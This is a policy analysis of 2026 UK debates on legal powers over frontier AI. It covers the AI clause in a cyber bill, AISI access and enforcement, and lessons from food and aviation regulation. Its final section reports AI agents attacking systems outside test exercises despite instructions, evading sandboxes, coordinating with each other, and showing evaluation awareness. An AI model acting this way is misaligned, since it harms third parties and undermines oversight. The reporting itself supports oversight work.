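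Miller thinks the attempt would not count as an incident under the bill, because nothing was stolen and no service failed. Narayan had named near misses as something the bill might address, but by Miller's account companies could still choose whether to report them. That seems a serious omission, because investigators can learn much the same from a blocked attempt as from a successful one, without anyone being harmed.

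The phrase "loss of oversight or control" is also unclear. Miller objects that a company cannot lose oversight it never had. If Larkfield's customer had never monitored its agent, the customer might argue that it had lost nothing. Ministers could probably fix this with regulations that treat a failure to set up oversight as a loss of it. Miller's firm works in AI security and could gain from tougher monitoring rules, but his point about the wording is fair.

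The definition is harder to apply to other cases. An attacker might trick an agent into sending out confidential files, in which case the agent is under the attacker's control rather than its owner's. An employee might give an agent permission to delete records and then be surprised when it deletes them. A developer might switch off an agent's safeguards for a test, as AISI does. If the definition excluded all three cases, companies could escape an investigation by describing an incident carefully, but including them would let inspectors look into many ordinary software failures.

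Ministers did little to settle the question in Parliament. When the Commons debated the clause in late November, Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what it would cover, and the minister replied that he might have to write to her, according to Miller. The summer's break-ins by AI agents look like obvious examples, but citing them would have required the minister to explain whether the clause covered a test that an American company ran on its own computers, and he may not have had an answer ready.

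### Narrow, or worldwide?

*Agentic AI resilience measures*, the government's factsheet on the clause, calls the power narrow. Smith reads the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to regulate AI companies anywhere in the world.

She writes that if an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, the bill could cover both the model and its developer as a critical supplier. The same could happen if the company built its system on an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. On this reading, the bill could cover Larkfield even if it had no office in Britain and no contract with a British customer.

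The two descriptions are compatible, because the factsheet's "narrow" fits the kind of event the clause covers, while Smith is writing mainly about which companies it could reach. Few incidents may qualify, but when one does, investigators could easily need information from a developer in California or China. If the clause applied only within Britain, they would be left questioning the water company about a model its staff had not built and could not examine. Other British laws already apply to companies abroad, as 4chan and Clearview found, though neither simply complied.

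Smith also fears that regulation will make Britain lose access to the best models. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Her worry is reasonable because Britain depends on foreign developers. But Britain had no law on frontier models when companies delayed those releases, so they must have had other reasons, such as data protection rules, online safety rules or commercial concerns. The EU does have such a law, but it could explain at most the difference of four percentage points, and probably less, because the EU differs from Britain in other ways.

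Her criticism about scrutiny is stronger. The government introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments in the Lords, long after MPs had finished examining the bill line by line. Two days before the Lords debate, she wrote that it would probably be the only real chance for either house to examine the clause. MPs debated the clause a month later, but by then they could only accept, reject or amend what the Lords had agreed, and the minister could not readily give an example of how the clause would work.

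Some peers were already uneasy about how much the bill left to ministers. In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tabled an amendment to remove the minister's power to change, by regulations, how Parliament scrutinises a code of practice under the bill. According to UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), he was following a recommendation from the Lords committee that checks such powers. The AI clause raises the same difficulty, because Parliament cannot easily judge a power when ministers will decide its most important terms later.

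Ministers can reply that AI changes too quickly for fixed definitions in an act, and that a consultation should produce better rules than a rushed amendment. Both points have some force, but they would be more persuasive if the clause settled who must cooperate and when, and left the technical details to regulations.

### Not yet law

The late-November debate did not complete the bill's passage. On 1 December, Downing Street still said the government "will pass" it and promised another amendment, which would commit ministers to reviewing whether the bill's rules should cover government services. Both houses must agree on the same text before a bill becomes law, so both would need to approve the new amendment.

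The promise followed a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. Prime Minister Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the attackers had used AI tools. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, he also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Ministers were asking private water companies and data centres to meet duties that the government had not yet decided to accept for its own departments.

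### Statutory powers for AISI

While ministers worked on their clause, some peers wanted to give powers directly to AISI. Lord Tarassenko, a professor of engineering at Oxford, proposed amendments 12, 85 and 86 on statutory powers for the institute. Mondaq links them to the Hugging Face breach and to the discovery that Anthropic's agents had caused similar incidents.

In the UK Parliament list of early September, Lord Clement-Jones's amendment 98 refers to a proposed clause headed "AI Security Institute: standards, inspection and enforcement powers". Judging by that heading, the clause would have let AISI, which had none of the five powers, set standards, check whether companies met them and act against those that did not. Ministers had ruled out such a role in 2023, when they said AISI was not a regulator.

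A more modest amendment would have given AISI's advice some legal weight without giving AISI inspectors. According to an explanatory note in the UK Parliament's August list of amendments, it would have required certain digital service providers to follow guidance from AISI and the data protection regulator when managing risks to their systems. Under the 2018 rules, that category covers cloud services, search engines and online marketplaces. Larkfield would have had to follow the guidance only if it ran one of these services, and the duty would have concerned the security of its systems rather than everything its model could do.

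Lord Birt, a former head of the BBC, proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience to replace the current mix of regulators. He argued that the bill covered only 12 sectors and left out too much of the economy. The office could have recommended adding sectors as threats changed. Lord Holmes, who had earlier proposed a single AI regulator in his own bill, supported him.

The government accepted none of this. Mondaq reports that the government rejected the idea of a single regulator, and that some in government did not want the bill to become an omnibus, a collection of loosely related measures. Ministers had said in 2025 that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

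Concern about creating an omnibus bill is a fair reason to keep a complete system of AI regulation out of a cyber security bill. A power for AISI to inspect models for dangerous biological knowledge would have fitted badly beside rules for water companies. But the government had added dozens of amendments of its own, including one on AI agents, so it could hardly object to late additions in principle. The concern also doesn't apply to giving AISI powers in a separate bill, which Labour had once seemed to promise.

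### An off switch and a ban

Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed new clause 12, which would have allowed Parliament to give ministers "last-resort" powers to shut down data centres or AI systems. Computer Weekly describes it as a "kill switch" for use if an AI system posed a catastrophic risk to people's lives, essential services or national security. Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, backed the clause.

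UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would also have required any report on the causes of AI emergencies to consider hostile uses of AI by states and others, cyber-attacks by autonomous systems, and the development of systems that could escape human oversight, including "superintelligent AI".

This would have been a power to prohibit, similar to the one that American officials had to improvise from export law in June 2026. Its attraction is that if an agent were spreading through hospital computers, officials would not have to spend the first day looking for a legal basis to disconnect it.

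The power to order a shutdown would be difficult to use. A data centre usually serves many customers, so shutting one down to stop an attack might also cut off a hospital's records. Someone would also have to judge within hours whether the risk was catastrophic. AISI might be best placed to advise, but only if it already knew the system, which would require access before the emergency. A British order would most easily stop computers in Britain, and the model might be running elsewhere.

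These are reasons to write the power carefully, with a narrow trigger and a fast appeal, as Parliament did for safety inspectors, but they do not seem strong enough to rule it out. The government still did not accept the clause, and its majority in the Commons made it easy to defeat other additions. On 16 June MPs rejected one that called for a strategy to reduce dependence on foreign technology, by 255 votes to 77 (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026).

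Sobel also brought a bill to ban superintelligence, usually defined as AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. A ban would work earlier than an off switch, since it would aim to prevent the dangerous system from existing. But it would need a test that developers and courts could apply before anyone had built such a system. A limit on computing power would be easy to measure but might miss a more efficient model. A limit on capability would be closer to the danger, but a developer might discover only after training that it had crossed the limit. Ministers did not adopt the bill, and a backbencher's bill rarely becomes law without the government's help.

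### Two committees ask for a wider law

Parliament's committees reached a similar view of the existing law for different reasons. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator because of AI's risks to human rights. A law that broad could cover both an unfair decision about someone's benefits and the release of a dangerous frontier model, but it would take longer to write than a narrower one.

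In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*, which focuses more on developers and calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. SCL also reports that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access, and that former employees said commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives can discourage staff from raising concerns.

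The committee listed ten weaknesses in British law. The right-hand column of the table shows how a new law might deal with each one in Larkfield's case.

| Weakness the committee identified | What closing it could mean for Larkfield |
|---|---|
| No definitions of unacceptable harm or risk thresholds | The law would set out how much help with building a weapon is too much |
| No statutory power of access to models | Larkfield would have to hand over its model for testing |
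| No independent verification of developers' safety claims | Outside evaluators would check whether its safeguards work as it says |
| Weak controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | Larkfield would have to stop an unreleased model from getting out of a test |
| No compulsory, independently scrutinised assessment before high-risk systems are deployed | It could not launch next month without one |
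| No compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses | It would have to report an escape attempt that its defences had blocked |
| No power to restrict or halt unsafe development and deployment | Officials could pause a training run or delay the launch |
| Too few safeguards for models whose release is irreversible | It would face extra checks before publishing weights that anyone could copy |
| Inadequate liability and routes to redress | A person harmed by the model would know whom to sue |
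| Too little protection for whistleblowers | An engineer could report a danger without risking their job |

Only the second and seventh weaknesses are plainly about missing powers, while most of the others are about missing duties, standards or rights. That balance seems right given the Grok case, in which Ofcom had strong powers but no suitable duty to enforce.

The government's AI clause would address few of the ten. It could lead to access to a model after an incident, and perhaps to some independent testing. It would not set risk thresholds or require an assessment before release. On Miller's reading, it would not require anyone to report near misses either.

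The committee wants ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide what risks society should accept, and AISI to supply the technical evidence for those decisions. A new statutory regulator, separate from AISI, would enforce the resulting rules. It could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control.

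Suppose ministers decided that no model on general sale should be able to guide a beginner through making a nerve agent. AISI would work out how to test for that ability and advise on how reliable the test was. If Larkfield's model failed, the regulator could delay its release until independent evaluators confirmed that new safeguards worked. Larkfield would have the right to challenge the decision. If the company later made important changes to the model's capabilities or safeguards, the model would need a new assessment.

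The first step, setting an acceptable level of risk, may be the hardest. The EU's legislators left that level open, and British ministers may be just as reluctant to name a figure. Any threshold would invite blame from a company whose product it blocked or from the public after an accident it allowed. The committee is nevertheless right that this is a political choice. AISI's scientists can estimate how much a model helps an attacker, but they have no special expertise in how much help the public should tolerate.

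The report also argues that safeguards would help the economy by giving businesses, especially small ones, the confidence to use AI, and that Britain could export its skill in testing. Using productivity estimates from the OECD, the committee calculates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. This estimate does not measure how much of the gain depends on regulation, and the cost of delayed products would reduce any benefit.

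### The government's answer so far

Governments normally reply to a select committee within two months, so a formal answer to *Guardrails for Growth* would be due by January 2027. Burnham gave an indication of his thinking on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other Commons committees, and read out AISI's warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The directors had added that they remained highly uncertain about this.

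Burnham responded mainly with diplomacy, money and a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Budget provided another £500 million for work that includes testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The next day, 10 Downing Street announced that Britain will also use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement on AI safety, called the "Manchester Compact".

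Burnham wants other countries to accept the principles that developers should report incidents quickly and that independent experts should be able to check how they manage risks. *Guardrails for Growth* recommends putting both into British law. Burnham's announcement does not promise an AI Safety and Security Bill or a new regulator. Instead, he asks companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with evaluations, which continues the existing voluntary system.

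An international agreement would have advantages over a British statute, since most frontier developers are American and might otherwise face conflicting rules. But the committee had warned ministers not to delay safeguards at home while seeking one. It also asked them to publish, within three months, their objectives for the G20 presidency, the ministers responsible and milestones.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill had been in Parliament for more than a year by December 2026, and its AI clause will need regulations before it has any effect. Even if ministers introduced the committee's bill in the next session and it moved at the same pace, the new regulator would be unlikely to start work before 2028.

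## Whether the body that assesses risk should also enforce

The Commons business committee wants a regulator separate from AISI, while some campaigners want AISI itself to be the regulator. They disagree over whether one body should be both the *assessor*, which finds out how large a risk is, and the *enforcer*, which makes companies act on it. Governments have faced the same choice with chemicals, food and aircraft. Their experience favours two bodies, as long as the assessor has its own right to obtain the evidence and somebody is required to respond publicly to its findings.

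### Three plans for AISI

In September 2024, while Labour was still preparing an AI bill, the Tony Blair Institute made the fullest British case for separating assessment from enforcement. Its paper *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) proposed that Parliament give AISI its own statute and independence from ministers, but not make it a regulator. AISI would develop tests and standards, monitor whether companies met their legal duties, and publish the results. Existing regulators would enforce those duties, and a new one might eventually join them. Until then, ministers could penalise companies based on evidence from AISI.

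The think tank's model was the National Data Guardian, who issues guidance on the use of patients' data in England. The guardian is independent of the health department but has no regulatory powers, which belong to the data protection regulator. The think tank also cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a warning. Ministers had intended the centre to become an independent body, but it never did, and the think tank thought this had made it less effective.

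People from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed to the paper, along with academics and independent researchers, though contributors did not necessarily endorse all of it. AI companies have an interest in a tester that cannot fine them, which is a reason to examine the argument closely but not to dismiss it.

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes giving AISI enforcement powers. AISI would license companies to train models using more than 10^25 arithmetical operations, to run very large data centres, and to build applications on licensed models. It would also enforce bans on certain capabilities, such as escaping from a test environment. A new AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown, and a separate group of scientists would advise the board. ControlAI wrote that the government had already promised to turn AISI from an advisory body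 into a statutory one. But a body can be statutory without being a regulator, as the National Data Guardian is.

The Ada Lovelace Institute took a third position in May 2024, arguing that AISI and sector regulators should both have legal powers to access models, training data and documentation, and to block unsafe releases. AISI would also work with sector regulators to test products where people use them. If a hospital bought a chatbot, for example, AISI and the medicines regulator could test how doctors used its advice, which tests of the underlying model alone would miss.

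### Reasons to keep testing and enforcement apart

The Tony Blair Institute's main argument is that companies would probably trust AISI less, and show it less, if it could fine them. American aviation provides some evidence for this. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, invited pilots and air traffic controllers to report their own mistakes. Many distrusted an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA began collecting the reports instead the following year. NASA removes names before it passes on the lessons, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. People have since filed well over a million reports.

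Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that attacks models' safeguards, describes a similar relationship with developers. He said companies try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Engineers would probably speak less freely if their company's lawyers had to approve what they said.

But giving the power to fine to a separate body protects candour only if the law also limits what that body may do with information that companies volunteer. Under the Tony Blair Institute's plan, AISI would report publicly on compliance, and ministers could use its evidence to punish companies. Larkfield's lawyers would have almost as much reason to be careful with AISI as if it issued the fines itself. NASA gained pilots' trust because it kept their names from the FAA and because the FAA promised not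 to punish most of them.

The Commons committee accepts another argument for separation, which is that scientists should not decide how much risk is acceptable. That decision depends on a model's benefits, who would face the danger and how cautious the public wants to be. Voters can remove ministers who get this wrong, but they cannot remove AISI's research staff.

This premise is sound, but it does not require two bodies. Parliament or ministers could set the limit, and a single body could test models and enforce that limit. British safety inspectors already work this way, applying the duty Parliament wrote in 1974. The argument does count against ControlAI's plan, in which the regulator's own board would define the most important thresholds.

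Scientists also can't avoid every judgement of this kind. If a model completes a dangerous task in 2 attempts out of 100, AISI has to decide whether to describe it as capable or unreliable, and whether to test it for another week. AISI still makes these choices if a minister takes the final decision, so it should explain them in its reports, whoever enforces the rules.

The last argument for separation is that enforcement could take AISI's limited number of specialists away from testing, because it involves legal deadlines, disclosure of documents and appeals. If the institute ordered Larkfield to delay a model, AISI's best researchers might spend months defending one test while newer models went untested.

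Lawyers and caseworkers could take much of that burden, and an enforcer can also do research. The Health and Safety Executive, for example, has its own laboratories in Buxton. The main constraint is money. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimated that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and thought that scarce skills and computing power could make AI regulation even more expensive. AISI's current budget is well below that. If ministers gave it a regulator's work without enough money to do it, its research would almost certainly suffer.

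### Reasons to put them together

Supporters of a single body argue that only the testers fully understand the evidence. An official who reads a two-page summary may not know how much the result depended on the way AISI ran the test.

Existing regulators would struggle to fill that gap. The Tony Blair Institute noted in 2024 that the government had allocated £10 million to improve regulators' AI capabilities, compared with £400 million for AISI up to the end of the decade. In February 2026 the head of the Equality and Human Rights Commission told a parliamentary committee that the commission's budget had been frozen at £17.1 million since 2012, equivalent to a 35% cut. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that the regulators who gave evidence wanted more money and a coordinating body rather than a single regulator for all AI.

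An enforcer does not have to repeat every test. Courts decide cases on expert evidence they could not have produced, and AISI's scientists could similarly explain their findings to a regulator and answer its questions. The regulator would need enough specialists to know what to ask, but hiring them would cost much less than building a second AISI.

A stronger argument is that a company can ignore a finding if nobody can make it act. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared AI with medicines, where regulators can insist on evidence because they can keep a drug off the market. It argued that evaluations are "meaningless" without that power. That goes too far, because companies have fixed some weaknesses voluntarily, but they are less likely to act when doing so means abandoning a launch.

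Even so, the medicines comparison shows only that somebody needs the power to stop a release, not that the tester should hold it.

Supporters of combining the two roles also fear that separate bodies would wait for each other. AISI might wait for the regulator to say how much evidence it needs, while the regulator waits for AISI to reach a firm conclusion, and Larkfield could release the model before either acts.

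Splitting assessment and enforcement between two bodies can easily cause delay, though a combined body can also be slow. The European AI Office, which does both jobs, had not announced a compulsory evaluation four months after gaining the power to run one. A deadline would help in either case. With two bodies, outsiders can at least see which one is handling a case.

### What American scientists advised in 1983

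Congress asked for advice on the same question after public disputes over the sweetener saccharin, asbestos and other substances that might cause cancer. The National Research Council responded with *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). The report distinguished risk assessment (working out how much harm a substance might do) from risk management (deciding what to do about it). Many people remember it for that distinction, but it advised against putting the two in separate organisations.

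The National Academies' *Recommendations* chapter gives the committee's reasons for the first part. An assessment should describe the likely harm as accurately as possible, while the decision also has to weigh costs and values. If people suspect, even wrongly, that officials adjusted the science to suit a decision they had already made, both the science and the decision can lose credibility.

An industry proposal and a bill in Congress would have moved risk assessment out of the regulatory agencies. The committee surveyed how agencies were organised and found no clear evidence that greater separation reduced political influence on the science. It also saw drawbacks to separation. Assessors need to know which options officials are considering, because each option would leave people exposed to a different amount of the substance, and officials need to hear directly from assessors how uncertain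 the result is. Separate organisations might also deliver assessments too late or in an unusable form, and the reorganisation would be disruptive.

The committee thought the main problem was a shortage of data, which moving staff around would not fix. AISI's shortage is different because some of the evidence it needs already exists inside companies. A legal right to access models would give AISI new evidence wherever it sat in government, so access is probably more urgent than organisation.

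The committee recommended more openness rather than separate bodies. It said an agency should publish a written assessment before deciding whether to regulate. A panel of outside scientists should review the assessment before any major action or major decision not to act. The panel's criticism would not bind the agency, but the agency should discuss any important criticism when it proposed a rule, and a court might later consider its answer. In an emergency, the agency could act first and send its assessment for review promptly afterwards.

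Later critics mostly objected to the sharp separation of science from policy. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, argued that advisers and officials negotiate where the line falls in each case. Calling a question scientific can therefore keep the public out of a choice that is partly political. The National Research Council returned to the subject in *Understanding Risk* (1996), which recommended that officials and affected people help frame an assessment from the start. Its *Science and Decisions* (2009) kept the distinction but advised officials to set out the possible remedies before scientists began work.

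This criticism matters for AISI. Suppose it spent two months measuring exactly how much Larkfield's model helped with a pathogen, when the regulator only needed to know whether a particular filter would block that help. The work could be excellent science but almost useless to the regulator. Two separate bodies would have to talk before the test as well as after it.

### Food: one body advises and another decides

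In 2002, the European Union set up a separate body to assess food risks, the European Food Safety Authority, after the "mad cow disease" crisis of the 1990s damaged public trust. The authority's scientists publish their opinions on the risks. The European Commission, usually together with the member states, then decides what to allow and may also consider economic, social or ethical factors.

The arrangement can work quite quickly. In May 2021 the authority concluded that it could no longer consider the white colouring titanium dioxide safe as a food additive, because it could not rule out damage to DNA. Eight months later, in January 2022, the Commission adopted a ban. Both the scientific opinion and the decision were public, so anyone could compare them.

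Separating assessment from enforcement can also let officials put off a decision after the assessors have reported. The American seed company Pioneer applied in 2001 to grow a genetically modified maize in the EU. The food authority gave a favourable opinion in 2005, but the Commission repeatedly went back to it with more questions. In September 2013 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. The scientists had judged this product safe, but officials could use the same tactic to avoid banning a dangerous one.

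Under EU law on genetically modified food, the European Commission has three months after receiving a scientific opinion to propose a decision, and it must explain any departure from the scientists' advice. A similar rule for AI would make it harder for ministers to delay a decision because they don't want to upset an AI company or its government.

The food authority depends mainly on studies that companies submit, while AISI runs its own tests. Food companies submit studies because they cannot sell certain products without approval. Larkfield can sell its model in Britain without anyone's approval, so an AI assessor modelled on the food authority would also need a right to demand evidence.

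### Aircraft: an investigator that can demand but not order

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes and other serious transport accidents. It can enter premises, inspect records and subpoena documents or testimony, and if a company refuses, it can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. But it cannot ground an aircraft or fine an airline. It can only recommend changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration makes and enforces the rules for aviation.

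Congress created the board in 1967 with ties to the Department of Transportation, and cut those ties in 1974. Congress reasoned that an investigator often has to judge regulators' rules and conduct, which is difficult to do from inside the same department. This is perhaps the best argument for separating AISI from an enforcer. If AISI licensed Larkfield's model and the model then caused a disaster, AISI would have to investigate its own decision to grant the licence.

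The FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of one body both assessing risk and enforcing. The FAA had to assess the aircraft's safety and could refuse to certify it, but it delegated much of the assessment to Boeing employees. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The FAA had ample powers, but it needed an outside body, the National Transportation Safety Board, to point out its mistake. In September 2019 the board criticised the assumptions about how pilots would react to a malfunction and recommended that the FAA change how it checked those assumptions.

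The transportation board also has ways to encourage companies to cooperate. Manufacturers and airlines can lend engineers to an investigation, though not lawyers. The board does not assign legal blame, and people who sue for damages cannot use its reports as evidence. Companies can still be slow to provide information. Two months after a door panel blew off a Boeing aircraft in January 2024, the board's chair told senators that Boeing had not supplied the names of the employees who worked on such doors. Boeing provided the names soon afterward.

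When the board makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, the secretary has 90 days to reply in writing. The secretary must say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, and give reasons for any refusal. The replies are public. Companies and states that receive recommendations have no such duty.

By the board's own count, recipients have adopted roughly four in five of its recommendations. That is impressive for a body that cannot order anything, but the board counts a change to a training manual the same as a costly new part, and it judges for itself whether a response is good enough. Recipients might also have made some of the changes anyway.

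Regulators can take years to act on expensive recommendations. In July 1996 a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 near New York, killing all 230 people on board. That December the board recommended changes to keep fuel vapour in tanks from igniting. The FAA took some smaller steps, but did not issue its main rule on flammable vapour until July 2008. Part of the delay came from disagreement over cost, which a regulator has to consider. The FAA's duty to reply to the board could not settle that disagreement, but it did keep the FAA's position on the record.

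### Access, enforcement and a public answer

A British law could combine the board's right to evidence with a separate enforcer and a broader duty to answer. It would need at least four parts:

- AISI could require a model, related documents and the access it needed for testing. If a company refused, a court or the regulator would impose the penalty.
- A separate regulator could order changes, delay a release and penalise companies that disobeyed. It would apply limits on risk set by ministers or Parliament.
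- The company and the regulator would each have to answer AISI's serious findings in public by a fixed date, and give reasons for rejecting any of them.
- The regulator could not fine a company merely because of something it had volunteered to AISI, except in cases such as deliberate deception. It could still act to prevent harm.

Suppose AISI demanded access to Larkfield's model a month before launch and found that the model could guide a beginner through making a nerve agent. Larkfield might reply within five working days that a new filter solved the problem. AISI would test the filter, and the regulator would then have to accept the fix, order a delay or explain why it was doing neither. If the regulator let the launch go ahead and someone was hurt, investigators would know what the regulator had been told and how it had answered.

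The design resembles the Tony Blair Institute's in keeping AISI out of enforcement, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's in making access compulsory. It also fits the Ada Lovelace Institute's later research. *New rules?* (Smakman and Davies, 2024) compared British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions, and concluded that mature systems have several independent institutions that check one another, which makes it harder for any one interest to capture them all. It also warned that regulators can become less effective on safety when they must also promote innovation or growth. That warning applies to AISI, which currently shares a department with officials who promote AI.

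### What the middle design would cost

Two separate bodies would each need their own managers, lawyers and technical staff. The regulator would probably recruit from AISI, because it would have few other places to find people who understand frontier models. AISI could end up with more authority but fewer good testers. A levy on the largest developers could pay for more staff, as the Ada Lovelace Institute has suggested, but it could not quickly increase the number of people with the right skills.

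The design would also take time. The American transportation board can allow 90 days for a reply because the crash has already happened, but many models would be on sale before such a deadline passed. A public reply can protect people before release only if the company has to hold the release until the reply is published. Requiring even a two-week wait would be a mild power to prohibit, and developers would object to it, especially if other countries let them launch at once.

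AISI would probably lose some goodwill too, because Larkfield would know that a refusal could lead to a penalty, even if a court imposed it. AISI could reduce the damage by using its legal power only after a company refused a request. The limit on fines would also help, but companies might abuse it by volunteering damaging documents to AISI so that the regulator could not punish them. To prevent this, the law would have to let the regulator use the same facts if it obtained them independently.

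Publishing the answers is risky because a detailed account of how a model helps make a weapon could help someone make one. AISI could publish a summary and give the full finding to a small group of MPs with security clearance, but officials could use that secrecy to hide an embarrassing answer. A company might meet its duty to answer by sending a page of vague assurances, so AISI would need the right to publish its own view of the answer.

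AISI currently has no such right, and published its November 2026 letter about losing control of AI because Burnham asked it to. On the day Burnham discussed the warning with MPs, Anthropic's chief executive said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). There is no evidence that AISI's letter caused the delay. No law required Anthropic to delay, or to explain what would have to improve before work resumed.

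A new regulator would take years to set up, but Parliament could introduce AISI's right of access and the duty to answer sooner, because neither requires agreement on how much risk is acceptable. The Tony Blair Institute suggested letting ministers impose penalties in the meantime, which would fill the gap, but it also warned against politicising enforcement. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic shows the risk of letting a minister act without first publishing an assessment. The law could require British ministers to publish AISI's finding with any order they made, or within days in an emergency, so that Parliament and the courts could see whether the evidence supported the order.

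## Hard cases: where legal powers stop

A legal power is useful only if a duty covers what the company did, the company is within reach of the law, and somebody can still change or withdraw the model. Events in 2026 put each of these conditions in doubt, even where regulators have far more power than AISI has.

### A bad result before release

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a new test that AISI built before the model's release to see how it behaves when it is stuck. AISI gave Astra simulated cyber-security exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so Astra could not reach any real system. AISI wanted to see whether Astra would keep to the exercise or attack outside software projects.

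Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block this kind of activity in the finished product.

The wording of the instructions made a big difference. In earlier counts that OpenAI published, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. Many customers won't write clear instructions, and even a rate of 2 in 500 could matter for a model that carries out millions of tasks. Both points weaken the argument a developer could make from these numbers, that customers only need to write clear instructions. Nobody knows how many real tasks would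 be as likely to make Astra misbehave as AISI's exercises were.

AISI's main doubt about its result was that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacked only when it rightly believed the targets were fake, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do to real systems. But other developers' models had wrongly called real systems simulated before attacking them, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's test in July.

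OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September with the classifiers on and a separate system monitoring for misbehaviour whenever the model used tools. Transformer still called the launch irresponsible, partly because of AISI's finding. If OpenAI had released the version that AISI tested, it could not have replied that customers were getting a safer one.

In Britain, AISI and ministers could have asked OpenAI to wait, but they could not have ordered it to if it refused.

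A regulator of the kind the Commons business committee wants could have given one, but OpenAI would have had plenty of evidence to cite on appeal. In OpenAI's own simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although it had looked worse than Sol in AISI's test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for three days and found that at one high setting it showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

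That awareness could distort both kinds of result. A model may behave better than usual if it predicts that it will be graded, or worse if it classifies its targets as fake. A tribunal would have to decide which was more likely, though scientists have not settled the question.

AISI's tests can also contain ordinary mistakes. Help Net Security reports that when AISI tested two OpenAI models on a simulated company network later in the year, a misconfigured router gave them an easier starting point than it had intended. AISI disclosed the error itself, but a company's lawyers would use a similar error to challenge its findings.

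The European Commission would have had a legal basis to act, since the AI Act requires providers to reduce systemic risks and the Commission counts cyber-attacks among them. Companies that signed the code of practice, as OpenAI did, promise to send the AI Office a safety report on each new model, normally by the time they put it on the market. A report can therefore arrive on launch day, which leaves officials no time to read it before customers have the model. AISI had no duty to warn the Commission, and did not publish its own account of the test until 28 September, 25 days after the release began. The Commission could have restricted Astra after the launch, but would probably have been too slow to do so before it.

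In the United States, no federal official had clear authority to forbid the launch on safety grounds. Lutnick could have sent another export letter, but American customers could have kept using the model.

California's law might have been the easiest to apply. OpenAI classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, and its framework requires safeguards at that level. Releasing the model without them would probably have broken the safety plan that California makes large developers publish and follow. The state's attorney general could have sought a penalty, but only after the release and without any power to undo it. OpenAI could also have weakened the plan first, because the law lets a developer change its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

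### Harm during a developer's own tests

In July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI escaped a cyber-security exercise and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. More than a thousand agents had found one another on an unauthorised message board, and hundreds joined the attack, according to Transformer. OpenAI later found that its models had also used exposed login details on other services, according to Mondaq (2026). In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health statistics website and opened non-public files.

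None of this required a release, but duties under the EU's AI Act mostly depend on a company placing a model on the market, which means first making it available in the EU as part of its business. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point. Under the Act's preamble, a model may also stay outside the rules if its developer uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. On that reading, a developer could keep its most capable model for its own research and have very few obligations to the Commission.

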